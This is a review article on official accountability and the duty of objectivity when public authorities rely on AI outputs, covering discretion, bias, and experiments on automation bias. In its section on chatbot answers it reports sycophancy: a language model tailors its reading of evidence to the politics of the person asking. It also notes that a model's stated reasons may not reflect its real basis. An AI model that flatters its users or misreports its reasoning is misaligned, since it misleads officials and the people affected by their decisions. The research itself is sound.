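# Official Accountability for Decisions Based on AI Outputs

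## How AI outputs enter official decisions

Public authorities decide very large numbers of individual cases when they grant benefits, assess taxes, issue permits, fine drivers and open inquiries into families. For most of the twentieth century, people working from files made these decisions, but software now does a growing part of the work. In a fully automated decision, the software issues the decision and no person considers the individual case. More often, the software produces a score, classification, recommendation or text, and an official uses this AI output to reach a decision that formally remains the official's own. This is usually called decision support. "Official" covers anyone who exercises public power or prepares its exercise, from a caseworker to the head of an agency.

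Officials have a duty of objectivity, which means deciding impartially and on relevant grounds, and in some countries they can be personally liable for breaching it. These rules developed when officials themselves worked out the decisions they signed. When software supplies part of the reasoning, it is less clear who can explain a wrong decision and who should bear the consequences.

In the survey behind the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 27 of 36 member countries (75%) reported using AI in public services, and 15 (42%) reported using generative AI to write reports or summaries that inform decisions. Germany and the United States did not take part. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, so today's figures are probably higher.

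Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 US federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, 69% more than a year earlier. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier. The agencies marked 445 uses, about one in eight, as "high-impact", which means that the AI output is the principal basis for an outcome. The number of high-impact uses is a poor measure of how often AI supports decisions. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies removed 32 uses from the higher-risk class, and for more than half of them the agencies said that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, objected to this test in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. She said that when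 an output informs a person, it can be very hard to tell whether it is the principal basis, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process.

### Discretion

Discretion is the freedom the law leaves an official to weigh the circumstances of a case. The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic description in 1980, and *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) builds on it. Officials who deal directly with the public must constantly decide whether a rule applies and what it means for the person in front of them, and those choices add up to the policy that people experience. Discretion lets officials respond to circumstances the legislature did not foresee, but it also allows prejudice to affect decisions. Dutch officials who awarded student grants used to give women less because, they reasoned, women could sew their own clothes. One head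 of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

### One claim, decided three ways

Suppose a man claims housing benefit, and his brother has been sleeping on his sofa for two months and has registered at the address. Under the rules in this invented example, someone who lives alone gets the full amount and someone who shares a household gets less, but the office may waive the reduction where it would be unreasonable. In an office without software, a caseworker decides, perhaps after a phone call, whether the brothers share a household and, if so, whether to waive the reduction.

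A rule-based system is software that applies rules people have written in advance. It gets the man's address and wages from other public registers, so nobody asks about the sofa. Years earlier, a designer had to turn "shares a household" into something a computer can test, and chose "two adults registered at the same address". That choice was an act of discretion, and it decided this claim and every other claim like it. The waiver is harder to code. Bovens and Zouridis note that a law with an if/then structure translates easily into software, while a law that only lists interests for an official to weigh does not. The designer may have routed waiver requests to a caseworker or left the waiver out. The program calculates the reduced amount and the letter goes out. An official looks at the claim only if the man objects.

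*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014, and that they also settle about 90% of the 11 million tax returns people file each year. Civil servants handle the rest, such as benefit claims with a possible fraud risk or a foreign element. Over the years, the rules had become so embedded in the software that even the IT experts could not isolate them.

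Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that researchers disagree on whether rule-based software counts as AI. Either way, it can do similar harm. They give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment. Anyone can read this rule, but it may still discriminate against women on maternity leave.

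In other cases, the caseworker receives the same claim with a score. A machine-learned system has compared the claim with thousands of old ones and puts its risk of error at 17 out of 20. The caseworker still decides whether the brother counts and whether to waive the reduction. The score bears on neither question, since it measures only how closely the claim resembles past claims that turned out wrong. But because of it, she may well decide to demand bank statements, hold back the payment or have the man's home inspected in the meantime. A data scientist had already chosen what the model should predict, such as overpayments but not underpayments, and set the score that triggers a check. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) places both choices in that role, far from the people who meet claimants.

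The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a method simple enough for an auditor to see which facts raise a score. Rystrøm and colleagues call such models "glass-box". Even experts cannot usefully inspect the learned logic of a "black-box" model, such as a deep neural network, so a caseworker using one would get, at best, an approximation of the reasons for a family's score.

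In an office that uses a language model, the caseworker opens the claim and finds a half-page summary on top of a forty-page file. The summary lists two registered adults, the wages and the rent. It omits a letter on page 31 in which the landlord of the brother's flat confirms that it will be habitable again in March after a fire. Formally, the caseworker has all the discretion the law gives her, because no coded rule has defined the household and no score has ranked the claim. But she won't see the letter, which might have decided the waiver, unless she reads the file, and no person chose to leave it out of the summary. An outside company trained the model for general purposes, someone at the agency wrote the instruction on what a summary should contain, and the caseworker decides whether to read the file as well.

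If an official asks a model why it produced a particular summary, it will give fluent reasons, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that these may not reflect the real basis of the output. They also warn that agencies may be tempted to rely on a provider's general test results instead of testing the model on their own cases. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside models, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. According to Yoo and colleagues, Maryland has contracted with the AI company Anthropic for an assistant to help caseworkers verify documents and check eligibility, in a programme where staff process more than 150,000 documents a month by hand. That volume leaves staff no time to read every page twice and creates real pressure to use such tools.

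### From caseworkers to designers

A system designer who defines a term such as "household" exercises discretion that a caseworker used to have. Bovens and Zouridis traced this shift through two Dutch agencies. Officials at the student grants department once knew many of their applicants and judged each one's situation. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then fixed the assessment in such detail that staff mainly entered data from forms, and in the 1990s students began to enter the data themselves. Bovens and Zouridis call the three stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. The handling of traffic fines changed in the same way, but faster.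 From 1990 a camera photographed the number plate and a computer produced a fixed fine, and drivers who could prove that a road sign had been missing no longer got a reduction.

A designer who misreads a term such as "household" gets all the cases wrong in the same direction, whereas a caseworker's misreading affects only her own cases. The designers of the student finance system, for example, had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation.

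By 2020 Zouridis and colleagues had added data analysts to their account. These analysts search an agency's records for patterns and suggest which cases to check. Zouridis and colleagues also describe a small group of developers at the agency that collects Dutch traffic fines, who worked in a separate building and brought management ideas for new applications. The developers had no formal power, and a minister or senior manager had to approve their proposals, but in practice they steered much of what got built.

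The change has considerable benefits, since decisions come faster and an official's opinion of students with cars no longer affects them. But it is unclear how complete the shift is. Zouridis and colleagues limit their claim to large "decision factories" such as tax and benefit agencies, and they cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar in which officials kept their room to interpret and the technology merely concealed it. *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2023), a study of 549 Dutch inspectors, found that automation did reduce the discretion inspectors felt they had, but that this feeling did not explain the changes in how they enforced the rules.

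With language models, part of the discretion moves outside government, to the company that trains the model. Contractors also build much of the other software. Brookings found that they were involved in 72% of the fully operational US federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed the system's origin. Agentic systems, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, would make discretion even harder to locate, because there may be no single moment of decision to examine. Estonia is upgrading its public-service chatbot, Bürokratt, to make it more agentic.

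### What accountability means

Much of the literature starts from a definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens requires that the actor be obliged to explain and justify its conduct, that the forum be able to ask questions and pass judgement, and that the actor may face consequences. If the van driver challenges his award in an administrative court, the agency is the actor and the court is the forum. The agency must explain why it reduced the award, the judge can ask why registration at an address should settle the matter, and the court can annul the decision. If he went to an ombudsman instead, the outcome might be only a recommendation. Bovens writes of "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because many ombudsmen get results without being able to punish anyone. But some consequence must be possible, or the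 agency is only supplying information.

A forum can do little to hold officials accountable without transparency, but transparency alone is not enough. For example, Canada's federal AI register, first published in November 2025, lists 409 systems in 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found plenty about technical capability and efficiency, but little about the human discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems require. A claimant could learn from such an entry that a system exists and still not know whom to question about it.

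Responsibility is a looser term than accountability. It can mean that a task belongs to someone, or that someone takes it seriously, and a caseworker can be responsible in both senses without having to explain herself to anyone. "Accountable" is often used as similar praise. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* calls this usage accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism. The question of who must answer to whom concerns only the mechanism. Liability is a narrower term for a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. It is one possible consequence of an accountability process, but it can also arise without any real account, as when an agency pays a claimant and nobody establishes what went wrong. Finland's constitutional term "official accountability" is close to liability, since it refers to an official's personal legal responsibility for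 the lawfulness of official acts.

Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that when an official uses AI for decision support, a forum must examine both how the system arrived at its output and what part the output played in the decision. The actors in both inquiries are people and organisations, namely the providers who build the system and the public bodies that buy and use it. For the scored claim, the agency would have to justify the model, and the caseworker would have to say what she did because of the score of 17. The forum would need both accounts to judge whether the score was sound and whether it influenced her decision.

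Even before AI, forums struggled to find the right person to question, because many officials contribute to policies and decisions. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways to deal with it. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, as courts often do. It can hold the minister or agency head responsible for everyone below, as parliaments normally do. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, which Bovens thinks suits only small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each official on their own contribution. He considers this last strategy the fairest, but it also requires the most evidence. In the case of the missing letter, the forum would need records of the instruction the agency gave the model, the summary the model produced, and whether the caseworker ever opened page 31.

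## What the duty of objectivity requires

In most European legal systems, a court or ombudsman that questions an official judges her partly by whether she met a duty to be objective. "Objective" has several meanings, and an official who relies on AI can be objective in one sense but not in another.

Objectivity can mean impartiality between people. An impartial official has nothing to gain from the outcome and favours nobody. If she decides her own sister's claim, she isn't impartial, even if she gets the amount right.

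Objectivity can also mean deciding on relevant grounds and good evidence. The Dutch head of department who saw a student arrive by car may well have been impartial, since he would presumably have treated any student with a car the same way. But a car is poor evidence that someone can pay for an education, and the student may have borrowed it.

A third meaning is rule-following that leaves no room for personal judgement. The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call this "mechanical objectivity". In *Objectivity* (2007) they describe the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who for years drew the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical. When he photographed them in the 1890s, he found that real splashes were irregular and that he had been drawing an ideal. Many scientists of his time came to prefer procedures that kept the observer's judgement out. In *Trust in Numbers*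 (1995) Theodore Porter argues that government officials similarly turn to standard calculations when outsiders distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, made its cost-benefit analysis more uniform after railways, utilities and rival agencies attacked its projects. The Dutch traffic cameras with their fixed fines are objective in this sense.

### What the law demands

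In the UK, the best-known statement of the duty is one of the seven Nolan Principles. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, an independent body that advised the Prime Minister on ethics, drew them up in 1995 as ethical standards rather than legislation. They cover everyone in public office and private companies that deliver public services. The Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020) sets out the principle of objectivity, which obliges officials to decide impartially, fairly and on merit, "using the best evidence and without discrimination or bias". The principle does not require officials to give up their judgement.

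Sweden's constitution imposes the duty in *The Instrument of Government* (2024), which requires courts and authorities to have regard to the equality of all before the law and to observe objectivity and impartiality. Since the clause lists the two separately, objectivity must require more than the absence of favouritism. The Swedish word for objectivity is *saklighet*, from *sak* (a matter or thing), and an official who observes it keeps to the matter at hand.

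Finland's *Administrative Procedure Act* (Ministry of Justice, Finland, 2003) has more detailed rules. Section 6 requires authorities to treat people equally, act impartially and use their powers only for lawful purposes. Officials must step aside if they or someone close to them is a party or stands to gain or lose from the decision, or if anything else endangers confidence in their impartiality. An authority must also acquire the information it needs, let the parties comment on evidence that may influence the decision, and normally state in its reasons which circumstances and evidence influenced it. If a decision clearly rests on wrong or insufficient evidence, the authority may annul it and decide again.

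Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to have their affairs handled impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. It includes a right to be heard before an adverse decision and requires the administration to give reasons. The article binds the EU's own institutions, but the Court of Justice treats good administration as a general principle that national authorities must also respect when they apply EU law.

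English judges developed similar rules case by case. An official must not act on irrelevant considerations, and in the *Wednesbury* case of 1947 Lord Greene gave the example of a teacher dismissed for having red hair. An official also must not "fetter" her discretion by closing her mind to exceptions that the law allows her to make. In *British Oxygen* (1971), a ministry had refused investment grants for any item that cost less than £25, which excluded gas cylinders on which British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million. The House of Lords accepted the refusal and held that a large authority may follow a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

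All these sources require impartiality and, in some form, relevant grounds and proper evidence. Mechanical objectivity has a weaker legal basis. Where the legislature has fixed an outcome, as with a standard traffic fine, an official must apply the rule. Where it has given her discretion, she acts unlawfully if she applies a rule without considering whether to depart from it. For example, even a caseworker who applies the rule correctly breaks the law if she always accepts the calculated housing benefit and never considers a waiver.

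### The argument from neutrality

Many people expect AI to make officials more objective. The argument is that a system treats like cases alike because it applies the same procedure to every case, and that it has no interest in the outcome because it has no career or relatives. On this view, an official who follows the system keeps her own prejudices out of the decision and so decides objectively.

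In *Assessing Automated Administration*, the legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) expect one algorithm used across a whole country to give more consistent results in tax, immigration and benefit cases than many separate officials would. If the algorithm turns out to be biased, an agency may find it easier to correct than to retrain its staff. American courts have disliked handing public power to private bodies because those bodies may serve themselves, but Coglianese and Lai argue that an algorithm built by a private company pursues only the objective its operators set. They add the condition that the operators act responsibly and under active public oversight.

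Rule-based software treats like cases alike only in a limited sense, because it applies the same test every time. But the designer's definitions determine which cases count as alike, so the housing benefit program treats a brother waiting for repairs after a fire the same as a permanent flatmate, even though the difference matters for the waiver.

Machine-learned systems learn which cases are alike from past data, and that data may record past discrimination. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that the Home Office was using an algorithm to sort visa applications. The Committee on Standards in Public Life noted that if officials had previously discriminated against applicants from certain countries, the tool would do so too. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Committee that Black people in the UK were eight times more likely to be stopped and searched, which is a serious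 problem for any model built on those records. Such a tool may be perfectly consistent and still repeat the old unequal treatment.

Deleting ethnicity from the data does not solve this, because a person's location can stand in for it. Some stand-ins are harder to spot. The Committee imagined a model that reads police interviews and learns to associate a defensive tone with reoffending. The tone might be a response to aggressive questioning, and officers may have questioned men and people from ethnic minorities more aggressively.

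Designers also have to choose between ideas of fairness. Women reoffend less often than men, so a model that ignores sex will overestimate the risk for women. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a UK government advisory body, warned that this could lead to harsher sentences for them. If the model includes sex, a man and a woman with otherwise identical records get different scores. Better data won't settle which approach is fairer, and an official who uses the score adopts the designer's choice, often without knowing that the designer made one.

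The claim that a system has no interest in the outcome is more convincing. Nobody can bribe it, and it has no relatives whose claims it could favour. But the people who commission and build the system do have interests. An agency that needs to save money has a reason to look only for overpayments, and it may also pay the supplier a share of whatever it recovers. A Finnish official paid this way would have to step aside, but the disqualification rules cover persons who take part in a case and would probably not apply to the supplier.

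A system can also make it harder to see that people made a decision. After schools closed for the pandemic in 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set A-level grades, and the government abandoned the results within days. Participants at the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Artificial Intelligence Seminar* (2024) noted that decision-makers had been told in advance what the algorithm would do and had chosen to go ahead. The algorithm worked as planned, but people blamed it when they disliked the outcome.

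An official who relies on a consistent and disinterested system may still not decide objectively. The system gives her mechanical objectivity, but she must also decide on relevant grounds, and its output may measure something other than what the law requires her to consider.

### Chatbot answers to officials' prompts

The argument from neutrality applies least well to language models, because the official supplies part of the input in her own words. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh 2026) describes small tests by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. The researchers wrote prompts like those they expected officials to write, changed details such as the minister's name or the source of an argument, and automatically sent many versions to language models.

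In one test, the prompt came from a policy analyst preparing for a hearing in the German parliament. She had to answer two emails about AI regulation, one from a centre-left politician's office and one from a centre-right politician's office. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported and asked for uncertainties to be acknowledged. The model's answer to the centre-left office was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and its answer to the centre-right office was that the evidence favoured caution, each with "medium" confidence.

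The test does not show how much of this reversal was due to the name, because each email also described its sender's worries, about market concentration in one case and compliance costs in the other, and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to the recipient. The test does show that the model tailored its assessment of the evidence even when asked for an evidence-based answer. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. A sycophantic model has no stake in AI regulation, but it still gives a biased answer to an official who wants to know which side is right.

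In a second, better controlled test, the researchers asked the model to rate an argument for keeping nuclear power in Switzerland on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed only the argument's stated source. It scored 0.78 when attributed to an economic institute at ETH Zurich and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model gave the lower score because the foundation was unlikely to make such an argument. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded an opponent.

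Marsh reports that in other cases similar changes made no difference, or the output included a note that the prompt was a request to support a presumption. He does not name the models, and he tested policy questions rather than individual claims. Still, official guidance often advises staff to add this kind of context, such as which minister a briefing is for. If case summaries are sensitive in the same way, two caseworkers could give the same model the same housing claim and get summaries that support different conclusions, because one asked for "the facts" and the other for "any signs of a shared household".

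Checking for errors would not reveal this, since both summaries could be accurate. It would catch only cruder failures, such as West Midlands Police relying on a football match that Microsoft's Copilot had invented. Marsh supports advice from the German government and others to try several prompts for the same question. That would expose some of the variation, but the official must then choose between the answers, and a prejudiced official can choose the one she likes. Switzerland's competence centre for AI requires officials to be able to justify a decision based on generative AI at any time. Marsh welcomes the rule but would like more concrete instructions on how to meet it.

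### The comparison with unaided officials

Defenders of AI reply that officials who don't use it are also biased and inconsistent. Simon McDougall of the UK's data protection regulator told the Committee on Standards in Public Life that "we are not moving from a beautiful neutral model". Coglianese and Lai cite research in which American judges' sentences varied with the defendant's race, and in which the results of disability claims varied markedly with the official who handled them. In another study, politicians who evaluated schools gave more weight to information that confirmed what they already believed.

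Several witnesses to the Committee also mentioned a well-known study in which Israeli parole judges became harsher just before lunch. This study is weaker support than the others. Critics later found that prisoners without lawyers, who tend to do worse, often had their cases heard last before a break.

The reply is right that it makes little sense to reject a tool for being biased if the officials it would help are more biased. Helen Margetts of the Alan Turing Institute told the Committee that some existing systems make bias impossible to measure, and that machine learning has exposed bias that was always there. AI may also make decisions much more accurate. Coglianese and Lai report estimates that machine learning could cut the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime, or help inspectors find up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules. Some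 of the Committee's witnesses could imagine the duty of objectivity one day requiring public bodies to use AI in certain areas.

But these are estimates of what would happen if officials used the predictions well. They support AI as a source of evidence, but do little to show whether a given prediction is a lawful ground for a given decision. Coglianese and Lai concede that a system may learn the biases of the people it is meant to improve on. With decision support, the official's own prejudices also still affect how she uses the output, so the relevant comparison is between officials with AI and officials without it. The difference has to be measured in experiments and in real offices, agency by agency.

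### What the Committee on Standards in Public Life found

The Committee on Standards in Public Life concluded in 2020 that the Nolan Principles did not need rewriting for AI, but that AI put the principles of objectivity, openness and accountability under strain.

The Committee called data bias a serious concern. It wanted public bodies to know how their systems were biased and whom this affected most, and to withdraw any system that kept producing biased results, but it did not think banning every biased system was plausible. In *High standards can help unleash the potential of AI* (2020), a post published with the report, the Committee added that technical solutions to bias did not yet exist and that it was unclear how the Equality Act applied to AI.

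It found that the government was failing on openness. Even staff at the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, who worked with the government on AI policy, could not find out which departments were using AI and how.

The Committee thought it too early to judge accountability, though it placed ultimate responsibility on the senior leaders who decide to adopt a system. It was not very worried about black-box models. It heard that most public bodies worked with simple data and could use understandable models with little loss of accuracy. Suppliers told it that they could often make their products more explainable but that public buyers rarely asked them to. In the Committee's polling, 69% of people said they would be more comfortable with a public body using AI if a person made the final judgement.

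Part of this reasoning is out of date. Witnesses had told the Committee that complex systems such as neural networks were unlikely to reach the public sector soon. Language models are neural networks, and by the summer of 2025, according to Marsh, more than 6,000 people in the UK government were using a chatbot called Redbox. The government wound it down a few months later because departments were moving to commercial products such as Copilot. The advice to choose a simpler model works for a risk score, but no simple, readable model can summarise a forty-page file.

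The Committee's later work did not fill this gap. Its *Submission to Lords Communications and Digital Committee Inquiry on Large Language Models* (2023) relied on the findings from 2020. For its 2024 update on *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, it wrote to 49 regulators and 31 public bodies, and 25 regulators and 13 public bodies replied. There was some progress. The equality regulator had issued guidance on AI, and the government had created a standard for publishing information about algorithmic tools and planned to make it compulsory for all departments. The Department for Work and Pensions said it did not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying payments. However, some regulators complained of crowded and inconsistent guidance. The update only summarised what the bodies said about themselves, and nobody tested whether decisions had become less biased.

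The Ethics and Integrity Commission replaced the Committee in October 2025. In *Ethics watchdog to help public bodies develop culture of 'everyday selflessness'*, Markson (2026) reports that the Commission will guide public authorities in writing codes of ethics under the Public Office (Accountability) Bill. Openness remains a problem where officials use chatbots. Marsh found that New Scientist obtained a British minister's ChatGPT prompts through a freedom of information request, but that the government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". In Germany, the digital ministry told AlgorithmWatch that its minister had not used chatbots in his official role, although he had told a newspaper that he often used them for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts.

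### An accurate score without an explanation

Suppose the caseworker with the housing claim has a much better tool than most. Her agency has tested the risk score on thousands of recent claims, and it finds errors more reliably than experienced colleagues do. But it comes from a black-box model, so no one at the agency can tell why this claim scored 17 out of 20. Whether she acts objectively in following the score depends partly on what she uses it for.

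The caseworker is impartial in her own conduct. She doesn't know the claimant, gains nothing, and would treat anyone with a score of 17 the same way. The agency as a whole may still not treat people impartially, because a model can be accurate overall and much less accurate for a small group. The Committee on Standards in Public Life gives the example of a skin cancer tool trained only on white skin. The caseworker can't detect such a fault from one claim, so the agency has to test for it.

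She also satisfies mechanical objectivity completely, which on its own counts for little in law.

The hard question is whether the official has relevant grounds and good evidence. She has a good case if she uses the model's score to decide which claims to check, because the score is the best available evidence of which claims probably contain an error. Her own hunch would be worse evidence and perhaps no easier to explain. She still needs some assurance that the model does not rely on an unlawful ground such as ethnicity, directly or through a proxy, and an accuracy figure cannot provide that.

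If she reduces the man's benefit because of the score, she no longer decides on a relevant ground. The legal question is whether he and his brother share a household, but the score reflects errors in other people's claims, which may have had nothing to do with shared households. Under the Finnish Ministry of Justice's Act, she would have to name the evidence that influenced her and normally let him respond to it before deciding. She could write "risk score: 17", but he could not show that the score was mistaken about him, because nobody can tell him what in his case it refers to.

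Officials often rely on instruments they can't explain. Few police officers know how a breathalyser works, and courts convict drivers on its readings. But a breathalyser measures the quantity the law mentions, the alcohol in a driver's breath, and experts can test the device and explain how it might go wrong. Even a more accurate risk score would measure something other than a shared household.

The Committee accepted that some systems need not be explained to the public, for instance where companies could use the explanation to evade detection, but it put the burden of justifying this on officials. It also thought that decisions affecting a person's rights were more likely to need clear, individual reasons. The caseworker can still use the score to decide that the claim deserves a closer look, then ask for the tenancy agreement and bank statements and base her decision on those. If they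 show that the brother is still paying rent on his own flat, that is a relevant fact she can weigh and include in the letter, whatever the score was.

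## How officials use AI advice in experiments and at work

A caseworker may treat a risk score as a reason to look more closely at a claim, or as the answer. To learn which people do, researchers have mainly given volunteers advice that is sometimes wrong and recorded how they respond. There is less evidence from officials who use AI in their daily work, and the best of it comes from a randomised trial in a Colorado child protection agency, where researchers could also see what later happened to the children.

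### Telling three patterns apart

Automation bias means following an automated output despite contrary evidence, or failing to look for it. Psychologists first documented it in aviation and healthcare. They distinguish errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output, from errors of omission, where the person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. People reject an output in favour of their own judgement even when they have evidence that the system is more reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

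Selective adherence means following an output mainly when it confirms what one already believes, for instance a stereotype about the claimant.

Suppose a system flags 100 housing benefit claims for a check, 80 of them rightly and 20 wrongly. A caseworker with automation bias accepts many of the wrong flags although the files contradict them, while one with algorithm aversion rejects many of the right ones. A caseworker shows selective adherence if she accepts flags on people with Moroccan names but rejects equally well-supported flags on people with Dutch names, so a researcher has to sort the flags by claimant to detect it. The researcher can learn little about these patterns from the total number of flags a caseworker rejects, because one who rejects 20 may have caught every mistake the system made or may have rejected 20 right flags and accepted all the wrong ones.

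Measuring how often people accept bad advice only works if the researcher knows the right answer, and for many official decisions nobody does. Some researchers therefore give everyone the same advice but tell half of them that it comes from an algorithm and the other half that it comes from a human expert. If people follow the algorithm more often, they have automation bias in a narrower sense. The two methods can give different results, because someone who accepts bad advice equally often from an algorithm and a human expert has automation bias by the first method but not by the second.

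### Three Dutch experiments

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that used the second method. Participants acted as board members of a fictional secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. Each participant had to choose one to let go.

For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants who dismissed her were following the score over the written evaluations.

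The first two experiments used ordinary citizens, who can sit on Dutch school boards. The third used civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies. In the second and third experiments, the researchers also gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, in half the cases.

| Participants | Followed the score: from an algorithm / from human experts | Followed the score: Moroccan name / Dutch name |
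|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% / 11.9% | not tested |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% / 9.5% | 12.3% / 8.6% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% / 8.6% | 5.0% / 8.3% |

The comparison of names covers only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third.

Citizens responded almost the same way whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. Together, the first two experiments were large enough to detect a gap of about five percentage points, so a smaller bias could have gone unnoticed. Around one in ten participants followed the score when it contradicted the written evaluation, about as often with consultants' scores as with an algorithm's. Most participants relied on the written evaluation, but the experiment cannot show whether this was good judgement or algorithm aversion, because the invented teachers had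 no real future performance to compare with the score.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret the results for the two names in the second experiment as selective adherence, but the evidence is weak. The difference of 3.7 percentage points is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. It also comes mostly from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. These participants dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name in 12.9% of cases and the one with the Dutch name in 6.2%. When the score came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The contrast between the two groups may be due to chance, but it does not support the researchers' expectation that an algorithm's apparent neutrality would make people more willing to act on a prejudice.

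The civil servants, by contrast, followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants, and they were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to the study's timing, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a risk model that took nationality into account and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. The 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm in 6.9% of cases and the consultants in 8.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

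Other explanations are possible. A panel with links to the government invited the civil servants, so some may have given the answer they thought looked best. Training may also have made them less prejudiced, although Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this because other studies have found discrimination among professional officials. The experiment cannot separate these explanations and does not show how long any effect of the scandal would last.

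Courts provide some evidence of selective adherence in real decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky. In 2011, the state began requiring judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial. Judges released more people at first, but within a few years the increase had almost disappeared. They were also more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black defendant. Stevenson compared court records from before and after the reform, so the judges may also have responded to facts missing from the records. In laboratory experiments by Green and Chen, laypeople followed a risk score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

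### What lay volunteers and invented cases leave out

Volunteers usually have no experience of the job they are asked to imagine doing. Kahn and colleagues tested whether training matters by comparing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age, from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

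The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where the picture contained everything needed to identify the plane. Members of the public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected right recommendations more often than they followed wrong ones. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the source of the advice had undergone extensive testing, but this information made hardly any difference to the public.

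Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that military education explains the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the planes in the practice rounds. The public identified 52%, about the rate expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more common.

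Experts also sometimes abandon correct answers after seeing AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. Under time pressure, they did not give way to the AI more often, but their mistakes were larger.

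The study reports automation bias in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The share of wrong recommendations that the experts accepted must be higher, because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The same is true of the figures for the cadets and the public, so an agency cannot work out from any of these percentages how often its staff would catch a mistake.

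*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 studies of people working with AI. Automation bias appeared mostly among crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and was weaker or absent when experts worked in their own field. Even among experts, the results conflict, and many of the studies describe their tasks too vaguely for anyone to work out why.

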